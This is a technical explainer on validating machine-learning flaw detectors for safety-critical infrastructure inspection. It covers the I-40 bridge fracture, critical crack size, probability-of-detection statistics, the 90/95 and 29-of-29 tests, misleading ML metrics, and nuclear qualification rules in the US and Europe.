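# Validating AI inspection systems for infrastructure where missed defects are catastrophic

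## What an inspection must find and where machine learning comes in

Nondestructive testing (NDT) is the examination of a part for flaws without damaging it. A flaw is any imperfection, such as a crack or corrosion pit. Engineers call it a defect when it is serious enough to require repair or removal from service. Owners of bridges, pipelines, railways and nuclear plants depend on NDT because they cannot take a working structure apart to test its strength. Engineers have measured for decades how often an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. Machine learning models called detectors now analyze some of the inspection data and mark where a flaw may lie. A detector is one part of an inspection system that also includes the equipment, the written procedure and the human analyst. Validating the system means showing with evidence that it will find the flaws that could cause the structure to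 fail.

### The I-40 bridge

The I-40 Hernando de Soto Bridge carries an interstate highway across the Mississippi at Memphis. On May 11, 2021, inspectors who had come to look at its hanger cables saw a large fracture in a tie girder, one of the hollow steel beams that hold the ends of each arch together. The Arkansas transportation department classes the bridge as "fracture critical", which means that the failure of certain members would probably bring down part or all of it (Pezeshk, Camp and colleagues, 2021, *Data Analyses from Seismic Instrumentation Installed on the I-40 Bridge*). The authorities closed the bridge within hours and kept it shut for almost three months.

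Arkansas and Tennessee, which own the bridge jointly, had the broken steel examined in a laboratory. *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) traced the fracture to two cracks caused by hydrogen in repaired parts of a weld. The cracks most likely formed within hours of the repair, before the bridge opened in about 1973. One was 6¾ inches long and about an inch deep. The other was 8 inches long and went almost through the 1⅜-inch plate.

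The fabricator's own checks did not find the two large cracks. In 1982 a contractor tested the same weld with ultrasound, recorded one small flaw a few inches from them, classed it as slag (a residue of welding) and passed it. In the laboratory that flaw proved to be a crack 3/32 of an inch deep. The fracture later reached the outer face of the beam, where it appears to be visible in a kayaker's photograph from 2016 and is visible in drone video from 2019. State inspectors missed it each year from 2016 to 2020. According to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*, an account of the state's internal review, one inspector was responsible for that part of the bridge in four of those years and a colleague new to it in the fifth. The fracture's starting date remains uncertain, because Pezeshk and colleagues found the first sign of the crack in the bridge's vibrations only in 2018.

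In *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (UALR Public Radio, 2022), a Tennessee official says the 1982 test failed because the repair had made this weld wider than the others and the technicians "just didn't test a big enough area", though he adds that nobody knows this for a fact. If he is right, neither a person nor software could have found the cracks in the 1982 signals, because the probe never passed over them. The 2019 video did show the crack, but nobody reported it, so a detector might have prevented that miss.

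The 1982 result also mattered in 2011, when the Federal Highway Administration advised states to test welds in this grade of steel unless they had already done so. Arkansas did not retest because it had the 1982 test on file, which had wrongly cleared the welds. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a federal review of the inspection programme after the closure made 18 recommendations but found no compliance issues.

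### How large a crack may grow

A crack concentrates stress at its tip. Engineers express the effect as a stress intensity, K, which Sherman, Collins and Connor, in *A Potential Framework for Exploiting the Benefits of High-Toughness Steel*, build from three quantities. In its usual form the equation is

K = βσ√(πa)

where σ is the stress in the part, a is the size of the crack and β is a factor for its shape and position. When K reaches the fracture toughness of the steel, K_c, the crack runs. Solving for a gives the critical crack size:

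a_c = (1/π) · (K_c / βσ)²

A crack at the edge of a wide plate, for which β is about 1.12, has a critical size of about one inch when the stress is 30 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch) and the steel's toughness is 60 ksi√in. Steel twice as tough would tolerate a crack of about four inches, while the original steel under twice the stress would tolerate only a quarter of an inch. Sherman and colleagues report tests in which one modern bridge steel tolerated cracks 20 times as large as those tolerated by steel that just met the US toughness specification. The designer's choice of steel therefore helps determine how large a crack inspectors can miss without the steel fracturing.

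Real structures differ as widely as the formula suggests. The I-40 girder kept carrying the bridge with more than half its section gone. The Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio collapsed in 1967, killing 46 people, after a single steel bar in its suspension chain broke. *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge* (Bennett and Mindlin, 1973) concluded that a crack one eighth of an inch deep was enough to break the bar. The crack had taken 40 years to form. According to the US accident investigators' summary, *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge* (NTSB), no method of the time could have found it without taking the joint apart.

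Many cracks reach critical size by fatigue, which *Quantum sensors could spot hidden damage in the thousands of US bridges* (Krasnok, 2026) compares to bending a paper clip back and forth. Each heavy truck, or each rise and fall of pressure in a pipe, opens the crack slightly and extends it a tiny amount. Stress intensity rises as the crack lengthens, so growth speeds up. Santosuosso and colleagues, however, found no trace of fatigue in the I-40 cracks, which did not grow for years and then lengthened suddenly in three stages, probably when cold weather and heavy traffic together raised the load.

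A structure with a known crack can stay in use if the crack's growth is slow and can be calculated. Engineers estimate how long the crack will take to reach critical size and inspect often enough to have several chances of catching it first. In one case on file at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a plant kept a flawed part of a reactor lid in service because it calculated that the flaw would take 8.1 years to reach the permitted limit, with repeat inspections in the meantime. Damage tolerance, the design method behind such decisions, goes further and assumes a flaw at every critical location from the start. NTIAC's *A Technology Assessment of Probability of Detection (POD) for Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (2001) explains that safety then depends on finding and removing every flaw above an assumed size. That size becomes the detection target, the smallest flaw that an inspection is required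 to find. Safety depends on the largest flaw that the equipment could miss, as Lindgren points out in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, although vendors like to advertise the smallest flaw it can pick up.

### The main inspection methods

Visual inspection, at arm's length or from photographs and drone video, finds defects that reach the surface. In ultrasonic testing, a probe sends high-frequency sound into the metal and records the echoes. Eddy current testing uses a coil to drive small electric currents in the metal, and a crack disturbs those currents. This method is sensitive near the surface but weak at depth. Ultrasonic and eddy current testing can therefore give different results for the same part. The NRC's *Overview of Reactor Pressure Boundary Integrity Issues* reports that eddy current testing at the Oconee nuclear station in 1994 revealed 20 possible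 flaws in one tube, but ultrasound could not show their depth because they were too shallow.

Pipeline operators send tools through the pipe. Magnets on the tool magnetise the steel wall, and sensors record the magnetic field that leaks out where corrosion has thinned the steel. Railways mount cameras and lasers on vehicles to image rails, fastenings and sleepers, and use ultrasound to find cracks inside the rail.

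### From an ultrasonic scan to a repair

Reactor lid inspection is among the areas where machine learning detectors are most advanced. Between 60 and 80 tubes pass through the steel lid of a pressurised water reactor, and ultrasonic inspection of all of them produces about four miles of data. Only a quarter of an inch of that may need a closer look, according to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025). While the reactor is shut down, analysts review the data in shifts around the clock, taking about 90 minutes per tube.

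The Electric Power Research Institute described in a 2022 technical brief how a detector fits into this work. A probe scans each tube in the usual way, and the inspection team copies the data file to a local computer. The detector searches the data for arcs formed by echoes from the tips of a crack, and for breaks in the signal that travels directly along the tube wall. In less than a minute, it returns a report with the suspicious regions marked. The analyst examines each region to decide whether it shows a flaw, the edge of a weld or a harmless manufacturing mark.

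EPRI tried this at a US plant with 78 tubes, alongside the ordinary inspection. The detector marked about 2% of the data, which cut the amount to be read from 4.4 miles to 463 feet. About 13% of the marks had no identifiable cause in the metal. The assisted analysis took about four minutes a tube and reached the same results as the plant's qualified inspection vendor. This agreement is limited evidence, because the comparison cannot reveal a flaw that both missed. EPRI also ran the detector on old data from a US plant where human analysts had overlooked or misread real flaws in several successive inspections. It marked every flawed region, along with other material, for a total of 13% of the data. That is encouraging, but some of those analysts had seen the flaws and misjudged them, an error that marking the flaws would not correct.

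Once an analyst confirms a flaw, engineers compare it with written acceptance rules. NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 22, 2023* (2023) describes an examination of 66 lid penetrations at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania in April 2023. One penetration failed the rules, and the operator had to repair it before the lid could return to service. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defective rails* (2014) sets a similar rule for US railways. Once an owner learns that a rail has a listed defect, no train may run over it until the owner has replaced it, repaired it or begun a prescribed remedy.

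In June 2025 the Ringhals plant in Sweden became the first to use a detector in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, meaning one formally shown to meet its detection target. The detector's developers had to freeze the model beforehand so that the same data would always give the same output. The US trial had looser conditions, and EPRI's team retrained the detector on site with three files from the plant's previous inspection, which cut the share of the data it marked from 5% to 2%.

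### Scores, thresholds and errors

Developers train a detection model on examples that people have labelled as flawed or sound. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs come close to the labels. The trained model produces a score for new data, and the developers choose a decision threshold above which a score counts as a detection. A flaw is a hit if it scores above the threshold and a miss if it scores below. Sound metal that scores above the threshold is a false call.

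NTIAC traces the logic to the Second World War, when analysts wanted to predict how well radar operators would spot aircraft. Repeated measurements of sound metal give a spread of readings, and repeated measurements of a flaw give another spread, usually higher. For a large flaw, the two spreads lie far apart, and a threshold between them separates them cleanly. For a small flaw, they overlap, so no threshold can avoid both misses and false calls. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws but also flags more sound metal. Two rates describe the outcome: the share of flaws detected and the share of sound places wrongly flagged. The first is the probability of detection, which engineers usually draw as a curve against flaw size.

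In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) trained models on ultrasonic images of one steel plate and tested them on a section of pipe. One model missed 8 of 270 flawed images and made no false calls. Another missed only one flawed image but made false calls on 183 of 327 sound ones. Which model is better depends on the consequences of each kind of error. On a reactor lid, a false call takes a little of an analyst's time, while a miss may mean that nobody looks at that part of the data, so EPRI's developers set their detector to mark too much rather than too little.

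### Why accuracy misleads and real flaws are scarce

A quarter of an inch in four miles is about one part in a million. A detector that never marked anything would classify about 99.9999% of the data from such a lid correctly but miss every flaw. Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that are correct, is therefore a nearly useless measure when almost all the material is sound.

Elen and colleagues trained a neural network on a flat steel plate that contained four saw cuts, each about 100 millimetres long, and tested it on a pipe section with three cracks made by repeated heating and cooling. The test set held 128 flawed images and 352 sound ones. The network classified all 480 as sound, so it missed every flaw but still scored 73% for accuracy. Training on the same plate had produced good results on the other pipe section, so success on one specimen (a test piece with known flaws) did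 not predict success on another. The failure is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector has learned from and the data it is used on.

More examples of real cracks would help, but good maintenance keeps them rare. Lindgren, who works on inspection for the US Air Force, notes that when flaws begin to multiply in a part, engineers modify or replace it long before many examples accumulate. Making cracked specimens is slow and expensive. EPRI drew its training data from retired reactor lids, new lids and practice specimens, but these provided only cracks that ran along the tube, so it had to add cracks running around the tube as virtual flaws, which are recorded or computed flaw signals inserted into data from sound material.

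A small collection also covers little of the variety in real flaws. Two cracks of the same size can produce eddy current signals that differ by more than a fifth of the full screen height, and Lindgren counts up to 22 factors that can matter in a single fastened joint between two metal surfaces. He also trained simple neural networks on artificial data sets of 50 to 14,000 points. With the small sets, some networks had errors far above the average even when the data contained no noise, and he compares those outliers to a large missed flaw. Developers must also divide their real flaws between training and testing, because a detector may do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything that applies to new ones.

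## The probability-of-detection curve and the 90/95 rule

Inspection engineers prefer a curve of probability of detection (POD) against flaw size to overall accuracy, which gives a hairline crack the same weight as one about to break the part. They often reduce the curve to one number, a90/95, the flaw size for which a trial has shown with 95% confidence that POD is at least 90%.

### Origins in aircraft inspection

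*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) traces the mathematics to biology, where statisticians in the 1950s used S-shaped curves to relate the dose of a substance to the response it produced. An inspection trial has the same form, with flaw size in place of dose and detection in place of response.

Aircraft owners had a financial reason to adopt the method, because scrapping every part with a small flaw was expensive and they wanted to keep such parts flying with regular inspections. By the 1970s the US Air Force was measuring how reliably its inspections found cracks, in a programme called "Have Cracks, Will Travel". Researchers built POD curves into reliability calculations for reactor components in the 1980s and for large civil structures in the 1990s. In 1997 NTIAC published a data book with 423 POD curves. For visual inspection, the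 classification society DNV GL, which sets rules for ships and offshore structures, recommends a curve based partly on data and partly on expert opinion. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, 2026) uses that curve as a benchmark for a bridge-crack detector.

Two documents set out the standard calculations. The older is the US Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A, *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). According to its cover, it is for guidance only and may not be cited as a requirement. The other is ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (E2862, 2023), which first appeared in 2012 and follows the handbook's method for trials that record only hits and misses.

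The 90% and 95% figures are conventions. In aircraft work, experts choose a critical crack size, and engineers set the decision threshold so that a trial shows 90% detection at that size with 95% confidence. Bismut and Straub report that in 1979 Wood and Engle called the basis for both percentages arbitrary. The figures reflected how cautious users wished to be and how large a trial they could manage. Bismut and Straub object that choosing the threshold this way, without weighing the costs of repair and failure, may waste some of the information the inspection could give the owner.

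### The hit/miss model

The earliest estimates of POD divided the number of cracks found by the number inspected. This gave a single figure for all sizes, so analysts began to group the cracks by size and calculate a figure for each group. Narrow groups contained too few cracks for a reliable percentage, and wide groups mixed cracks that were easy and hard to find. A fitted curve avoids this problem because every flaw in the trial helps determine the whole curve.

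Let p be the POD for a flaw of size a. A straight line cannot describe p, because it would eventually fall below 0 or rise above 1. The odds of detection, p/(1 − p), run from zero to infinity, and their natural logarithm can take any value. The usual model, called logistic regression, therefore fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1·a

Solving for p gives the S-shaped curve:

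p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b0 + b1·a))

The number b1 sets how steeply the curve rises, and b0 then fixes its position. At the size where POD is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, so

a90 = (ln 9 − b0) / b1

To find b0 and b1, the software starts with guesses and calculates how probable the trial's results would be if those guesses were correct. It multiplies together p for each hit and 1 − p for each miss, with p calculated at that flaw's size. The product is called the likelihood. The software then adjusts b0 and b1 step by step until the likelihood stops rising.

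Many analysts use ln a instead of a in the formula. ASTM International notes that the logarithm forces POD to zero for a flaw of zero size. Without it, the curve can start above zero. One curve for human bridge inspectors, which Kompanets and colleagues take from Campbell and co-workers, implies a 38% chance of detecting a crack of zero length. The choice also changes a90/95, which in one Department of Defense example is 0.197 inches without the logarithm and 0.211 inches with it. In the same handbook, the department warns analysts not to try several versions and report the smallest a90/95.

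The model works only if the analyst knows each flaw's true size, size is the main influence on detection, and the result for one flaw does not affect the result for another. Detection must also follow the assumed S-shaped curve, which climbs to 100% for large flaws even if the real detection rate never does. In one case in the handbook, inspectors recorded many hits on very small flaws, probably because of noise. The fitted curve became so flat that some inspectors' a90 exceeded an inch, although none had missed any of the 12 flaws longer than about 0.15 inches.

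The trial must also include some misses. If the system finds every flaw, or misses everything below one size and finds everything above it, the software cannot find stable values for b0 and b1, and ASTM International tells the analyst not to use the curve. Testing a very good detector therefore requires specimens with flaws small enough for it to miss. The Department of Defense describes an ultrasonic trial designed so that the system misses about a third of the flaws.

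### A worked example

The following data are invented. A detector examines 60 flaws, ten at each of six sizes.

| Flaw size (mm) | Flaws | Hits | Share found | POD from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 93% |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 99% |

The likelihood is greatest when b0 is −5.87 and b1 is 1.68. The best single estimate of the 90% size, called a90, is then (2.20 + 5.87)/1.68, or 4.8 mm. Another set of 60 flaws would give a somewhat different estimate, and the true 90% size could easily be larger than 4.8 mm.

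The confidence bound allows for that uncertainty. Other pairs of b0 and b1 also explain the data reasonably well, and the analyst measures how much worse each pair does than the best one:

W = 2 × (ln L_best − ln L)

Here L is the likelihood of the pair and L_best is the highest likelihood. A small W means the pair remains plausible. For a one-sided 95% bound on a90, the limit from statistical theory is W = 2.71. Each pair within the limit gives its own POD curve, and a90/95 is the largest size at which any of these curves reaches 90%. In the example, the extreme curve is flatter than the best one, with b1 at about 1.17, and reaches 90% at 5.6 mm. The developer should report an a90 of 4.8 mm and an a90/95 of 5.6 mm.

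Kompanets and colleagues use a stricter limit of 5.99, which gives 95% confidence in b0 and b1 jointly. With that limit, the same invented data give an a90/95 of 6.2 mm, slightly larger than any flaw in the trial. Two a90/95 values are comparable only if the analysts calculated the bound in the same way.

A single result can change the estimate by as much. If the detector had missed one of the ten 6 mm flaws, a90 would rise from 4.8 to 5.2 mm and a90/95 (using the limit of 2.71) from 5.6 to 6.2 mm. ASTM International asks analysts to investigate a miss on a flaw this large, repeat the calculation without it and report both results. They may discard the miss altogether only if the system had no chance of finding the flaw, for example because dirt had clogged the crack.

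The 95% means that if engineers repeated the trial many times under the same conditions, a90/95 would be larger than the true 90% size in about 95% of the trials. In the remaining 5% or so, the inspection would be worse than the certificate implied. The system can also miss flaws larger than a90/95, although the Department of Defense describes the purpose of a trial as finding the largest flaw that the system can miss. At a size where POD is exactly 90%, the system misses one flaw in ten, and on the fitted curve above, it still misses about 1.5% of 6 mm flaws.

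### How many flaws a trial needs

The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 flaws for a hit/miss trial, and at least three times as many unflawed sites as flawed ones. It says that 120 flaws would give a noticeably more precise curve. The flaws should be spread evenly over the range of sizes in which POD rises, because flaws that every inspection finds, or that none finds, add little information. Specimen makers tend to supply too many large flaws because small ones are harder to produce. Where flawed specimens would cost too much, engineers can supplement them with physics-based models of the inspection, a method called model-assisted POD.

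Each flaw counts only once, however many times it is inspected. The handbook compares a trial to estimating the share of red apples in a barrel. If five people look at the same apple and agree that it is red, they learn nothing more about the rest of the barrel. Repeated inspections of one crack do show how much inspectors or probes vary. Rerunning a frozen model on the same recording does not show even that variation, because the model's output cannot change.

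Pooling different trials to reach 60 can also mislead. The handbook combines real inspections of four engine disks into one curve, with an a90 of 0.060 inches and an a90/95 of 0.132 inches. The bound is narrow because the combined data give a precise estimate of the average, but the curves for the individual disks lie far from that average. When the analyst instead predicts how the next disk inspection might perform, a90/95 rises to 0.788 inches, about six times as large. A developer who pools results from several weld types or plants could report a similarly misleading figure.

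A POD curve applies only to the conditions of the trial. The handbook calls for inspectors chosen at random from those who will do the work, and for the trial to use the same software and decision threshold as in service. After the trial, nobody should change the settings without running a new trial to measure the effect. The detector that EPRI retrained at a US plant would need new evidence under this rule, because retraining alters every score it produces.

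### The 29-of-29 test

Sometimes the owner cares about only one flaw size and wants a simple pass or fail. The tester then collects flaws of that size and requires the system to find all of them. Suppose that the true POD is 90%. If each result is independent, the chance of finding n flaws out of n is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.9^n. The tester wants this chance to be below 5%, so that a system with a POD of 90% or less would rarely pass by luck:

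0.9^28 = 0.052, and 0.9^29 = 0.047

The smallest test that can show a POD above 90% with 95% confidence for a given flaw size uses 29 flaws of that size, and the system must find all of them.

The weakness of the test is that it fails many good systems. If the true POD is 95%, the chance of 29 hits in a row is 0.95^29, or only 23%. Allowing a miss helps, but the tester must then count every way in which a poor system could pass. With one miss allowed, a system whose POD is 90% passes with probability

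0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1)

The first term is the chance of no misses. The second is the chance of exactly one miss, which could fall on any of the n flaws. The sum first drops below 5% at n = 46. Adding a term for each further miss gives the rest of this table.

| Misses allowed | Flaws needed | Chance that a system with 95% POD passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
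| 3 | 76 | 47% |

The tester has to set the number of misses allowed in advance. If a developer can respond to one miss in the first 29 flaws by adding 17 more and trying to pass the 46-flaw test, a system with a true POD of 90% has two chances to pass, with a combined probability of about 7%. Demonstrating 99% POD would take 299 flaws without a miss.

ASTM International treats this test as a separate method because it produces no curve. It also cautions that a system that detects flaws of one size with a given probability may still miss a larger flaw. A pass at 5 mm does not test engineers' usual assumption that a 20 mm flaw would be easier to find.

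### The signal model

Many instruments give more than a yes or no. An ultrasonic or eddy current probe returns a signal whose strength tends to grow with the flaw. Engineers write the signal as â, pronounced "a-hat", and fit a straight line to it:

â = β0 + β1·ln a + ε

The term ε is the scatter, the amount by which one flaw's signal differs from the average for its size. The model assumes that the scatter follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation τ. The system reports a flaw when â exceeds the decision threshold t. The POD is therefore the chance that the average signal plus the scatter is greater than t:

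POD(a) = Φ((β0 + β1·ln a − t) / τ)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. It equals 50% at z = 0 and 90% at z = 1.28, so the 90% size follows from

ln a90 = (t − β0 + 1.28τ) / β1

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that signals in per cent of full screen height follow â = 10 + 30·ln a, with a in millimetres and τ = 9. With the threshold at 40, POD reaches 50% at 2.7 mm and 90% at 4.0 mm. To find a90/95, the software estimates the uncertainty in β0, β1 and τ and carries it through to the POD curve.

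The minimum for this model is 40 flaws. It needs fewer than a hit/miss model because it uses the strength of each signal, while a hit/miss record treats a signal far above the threshold the same as one that barely crosses it. The Department of Defense handbook sets four conditions for the data. The chosen form of the equation must describe the average signal properly, the scatter must be equally wide at every flaw size, and the errors must be independent of one another and normally distributed. According to the handbook, if a condition fails, the software may still draw a POD curve, but the curve will be wrong. Analysts record signals lost in the background noise as "below this value" and signals that exceed the instrument's maximum as "above this value".

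### Why detector scores can break the signal model

A detector's score resembles a signal strength because developers compare it with a threshold. Treating the score as â would allow a trial with 40 flaws. Kompanets and colleagues considered this for their bridge detector and plotted its scores against crack length. The errors around a fitted line would not have been normally distributed, so they applied a threshold and used the hit/miss model.

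This happens because the last step in most detectors squeezes an unlimited number into the range from 0 to 1, and training pushes the result towards the labels, which are 0 for sound material and 1 for a flaw. Scores therefore bunch near the two ends. A flaw with an average score of 0.98 can score far below that but only 0.02 above it, so its scatter is lopsided. Flaws of middling size may score near 0 or near 1, so their scores scatter much more widely than those of large flaws. A straight line fitted to score against size would also pass 1 at some size, which no score can do. A developer could analyse the number from before the final step, but would first have to show that it meets the four conditions.

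Images need an additional step because a single flaw may cover dozens of pixels, but the analysis allows only one result per flaw. For ultrasonic images, the Department of Defense suggests averaging the three strongest pixels in a neighbourhood of about 50. Signal strength also leaves out the analyst's judgement. In noisy stainless steel welds, inspectors recognise a crack by the pattern of its echoes, and a strong echo alone is not enough to identify one. For this reason, Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) chose the hit/miss model when they compared a detector with human inspectors in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*.

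### POD and false calls at the same threshold

A detector that marks everything as defective has a POD of 100% at every defect size but is useless. A POD curve is therefore meaningful only alongside the false-call rate at the same decision threshold. To see how closely the two are linked in the invented signal example, suppose that signals from sound metal average 15% of screen height, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points.

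| Decision threshold (% of screen height) | 90% size, a90 | False calls per sound place |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.0 mm | 0.04% |
| 30 | 2.9 mm | 2.3% |
| 25 | 2.4 mm | 9% |

A developer who quoted the POD from the last row and the false-call rate from the first would describe a performance that no inspection in the table achieved. The same mismatch could occur with a machine learning detector if the developer measured POD at a low threshold and the operator later raised the threshold to reduce the number of marks.

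The false-call rate has its own uncertainty, and ASTM International requires analysts to report it at the 50%, 90% and 95% confidence levels. In a Department of Defense example, an inspection made no false calls at 150 sound places, but the true rate could still be as high as 2% at the 95% level. By the same arithmetic as the 29-of-29 test, showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 sound places without a false call. The handbook suggests 100 places for a 1% rate, which is enough for a rough estimate but far too few to show that the rate is below 1%.

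Analysts must also define what counts as one opportunity for a false call. If each pixel has a one in a thousand chance of being falsely marked, an image with several hundred thousand pixels will contain hundreds of false marks. The same detector can therefore have very different false-call rates per pixel, per image and per reactor tube.

Even a low false-call rate can produce mostly false reports when flaws are rare. The handbook gives the example of 10,000 parts, of which 30 are flawed, and an inspection that finds 90% of the flawed parts and correctly passes 90% of the sound ones. The inspection reports 27 real flaws and makes 997 false calls, so fewer than 3% of its reports are right. Its POD is still 90%, and the parts it passes are very likely to be sound. Whether it is worth using depends on how easily someone can check 1,024 reports.

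### Why machine learning scores do not translate into POD

Developers of detectors usually publish other measures, often recall, which is the share of flaws found in the whole test set. Recall sounds like POD but combines all flaw sizes. At the same threshold, the invented detector with an a90 of 4.8 mm would have a recall of about 95% on a test set made up equally of 5 and 6 mm flaws, but 50% on a set of 3 and 4 mm flaws. An engineer cannot derive the POD curve from recall without knowing the flaw sizes.

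Bismut and Straub show that the same problem affects the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-call rate as the threshold changes. An ROC curve from one trial is strictly valid only for the mix of flaw sizes in that trial. The Department of Defense advises against using ROC curves for inspection work, partly because they don't account for flaw size or for how rare flaws are.

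Accuracy depends heavily on the share of sound material, as the reactor lid data showed. The F1 score tries to correct for this by leaving out the sound places that the detector correctly passes:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false calls + misses)

F1 changes with the share of flawed parts, even when the detection and false-call rates stay the same. Suppose an inspection detects 90% of flaws and makes false calls on 10% of sound parts. On a test set of 100 flawed and 100 sound parts, it makes 90 hits, 10 false calls and 10 misses, so F1 is 0.90. On the handbook's 10,000 parts, of which 30 are flawed, it makes 27 hits, 997 false calls and 3 misses, so F1 is 0.05.

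Intersection over union measures how well a detector outlines an object in an image by dividing the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box by the total area the two cover. If a crack's correct box is 100 mm long and the detector marks only 30 mm at one end, with the right width, the score is 0.3. Many image tests require at least 0.5, so they would record both a miss and a false call, even though an analyst checking the marked area would see the crack. Kompanets and colleagues therefore accept an overlap of 0.2, or any case in which one box covers at least 80% of the other. Overlap scores can also make a detector look better than it is, because a high average over the cracks it found leaves out the cracks it missed.

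Mean average precision combines several of these difficulties. Precision is the share of the detector's marks that are real flaws. To calculate average precision, developers lower the threshold in steps, record the precision and recall at each step, and average the precision over the range of recall. They then take the mean over the kinds of flaw, and often over several overlap requirements. The inspection will use only one threshold, so good results at thresholds no operator would choose can raise a detector's average.

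To calculate POD from an image test, developers need the true size of each flaw and a record of whether the detector found it at the threshold intended for use. Few image collections include the sizes. Kompanets and colleagues had 6,163 photographs from bridge inspections, but for their POD curve they could use only the 239 in which they could read the crack's length from marks inspectors had made on the steel.

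## What standards and regulators require of a machine learning detector

A POD curve shows how well an inspection system performed in a trial, but someone still has to decide what performance is good enough and who must demonstrate it. Nuclear regulators have gone furthest in setting these requirements. In the United States, inspectors of reactor components must achieve a fixed pass mark in a test on specimens with hidden flaws. European plant owners have a method that combines smaller trials with a written technical case, and it has included guidance on machine learning since 2021. In most other sectors, the published guidance covers how developers should organise their work, and developers set the detection rate themselves.

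### The American performance test

Section XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler and pressure vessel code sets the rules for inspecting operating nuclear plants, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations make them binding. Appendix VIII of Section XI, which covers ultrasonic inspection, requires inspectors to prove on specimens that they can find flaws. It has a separate supplement for each kind of component. *Request for Alternative to ASME Section XI, Appendix VIII, Supplement 10* (2003) explains that Supplement 10, for example, covers the procedures, equipment and personnel used on welds between two different metals.

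Examiners divide the specimens into "grading units", short lengths of material that either contain a flaw or are sound, without telling the candidate which are which. To pass, the candidate must find enough flaws without making too many false calls. The first four columns below come from ASME's scale for pipe welds. The last two come from applying the arithmetic of the 29-of-29 test to the detection half of the exam.

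| Flawed units | Flaws to find | Sound units | False calls allowed | POD shown with 95% confidence by a bare pass | Chance that a candidate with 70% POD finds enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 55% | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 3 | 49% | 38% |
| 15 | 11 | 30 | 5 | 49% | 52% |
| 20 | 14 | 40 | 8 | 49% | 61% |

A candidate who only just passes has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, a POD of about 50% for the mixture of flaws in the test, far below the 90% in the 90/95 rule. The exam screens out people who cannot do the job. With ten flaws, a candidate whose true POD is 90% finds enough of them to pass 93% of the time, while one whose true POD is 50% does so about 5% of the time. But the exam cannot reliably separate a good inspector from a mediocre one.

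The test for written procedures is stricter than the test for people. The trial of a procedure must include at least as many flaws as three personnel exams combined, and the procedure must be able to detect every flaw within its scope. Candidates who measure flaws must also keep their root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight, within an eighth of an inch for depth and three quarters of an inch for length. The NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor lids in 2003. When it moved that requirement into its regulations in 2008, it applied the same detection pass marks to the people who inspect the lid tubes.

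The test depends on having suitable specimens, and the industry has sometimes lacked them. In the early 2000s, inspections at two plants found failures in a lid tube and in a weld between different metals (EPRI Journal, 2026). Regulators ordered expedited inspections of parts made with the same nickel alloys, but the inspection technology had significant limitations, and EPRI had to build new specimens before it could qualify better techniques. Realistic flaws are also hard to make. Supplement 10 originally required every flaw in the specimens to be a crack. Plant owners asked to use some artificial flaws instead, because implanting a crack means cutting into the metal and welding it shut, and the new weld changes the echo. A detector trained on specimens with implanted cracks might learn to recognise the repair weld rather than the crack.

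In NRC-sponsored work, Elen and colleagues reported in June 2025 that machine learning systems were nearly able to pass these tests for ultrasonic inspection of reactor vessels. A pass would be weaker evidence for software than for a person. A poor inspector who passes by luck affects only his or her own inspections, but plants everywhere can run copies of the same detector, and every copy would miss the same flaws. Developers can also produce new versions quickly. A detector with a POD of 70% has a 38% chance of finding at least eight flaws out of ten. A developer who entered three such versions, each tested on fresh flaws, would have a 76% chance of getting at least one through.

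### Technical justification and trials in Europe

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) is a group led by nuclear plant owners that dates from 1992. Under its general method, now in its fifth issue as the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the plant owner first specifies the component, the types and sizes of flaw that the inspection must find, and the performance it must reach. The method has no table of pass marks. An independent panel called the qualification body then judges whether the inspection meets the owner's specification. If nobody can say what kind of flaw to expect or where, ENIQ considers qualification impossible.

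The evidence consists of practical trials on specimens, as in the United States, and a technical justification. The technical justification is a written file of everything else known about the inspection, including laboratory measurements, computer models, experience at other plants and reasoning from physics. ENIQ relies on this file because a purely statistical proof often needs more flaws than anyone can afford to make, and because realistic specimens can reproduce only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur.

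Engineers can use physics to generalise from a few specimens. A crack tilted away from the probe returns a weaker echo than one that faces it. If engineers calculate which tilt and position give the weakest echo, and the inspection finds a crack placed that way, they can argue that it would find easier ones too. ENIQ calls such difficult cases "worst-case" flaws. The argument depends on the calculation being correct and on whoever reads the data recognising a stronger echo at least as readily as a weaker one.

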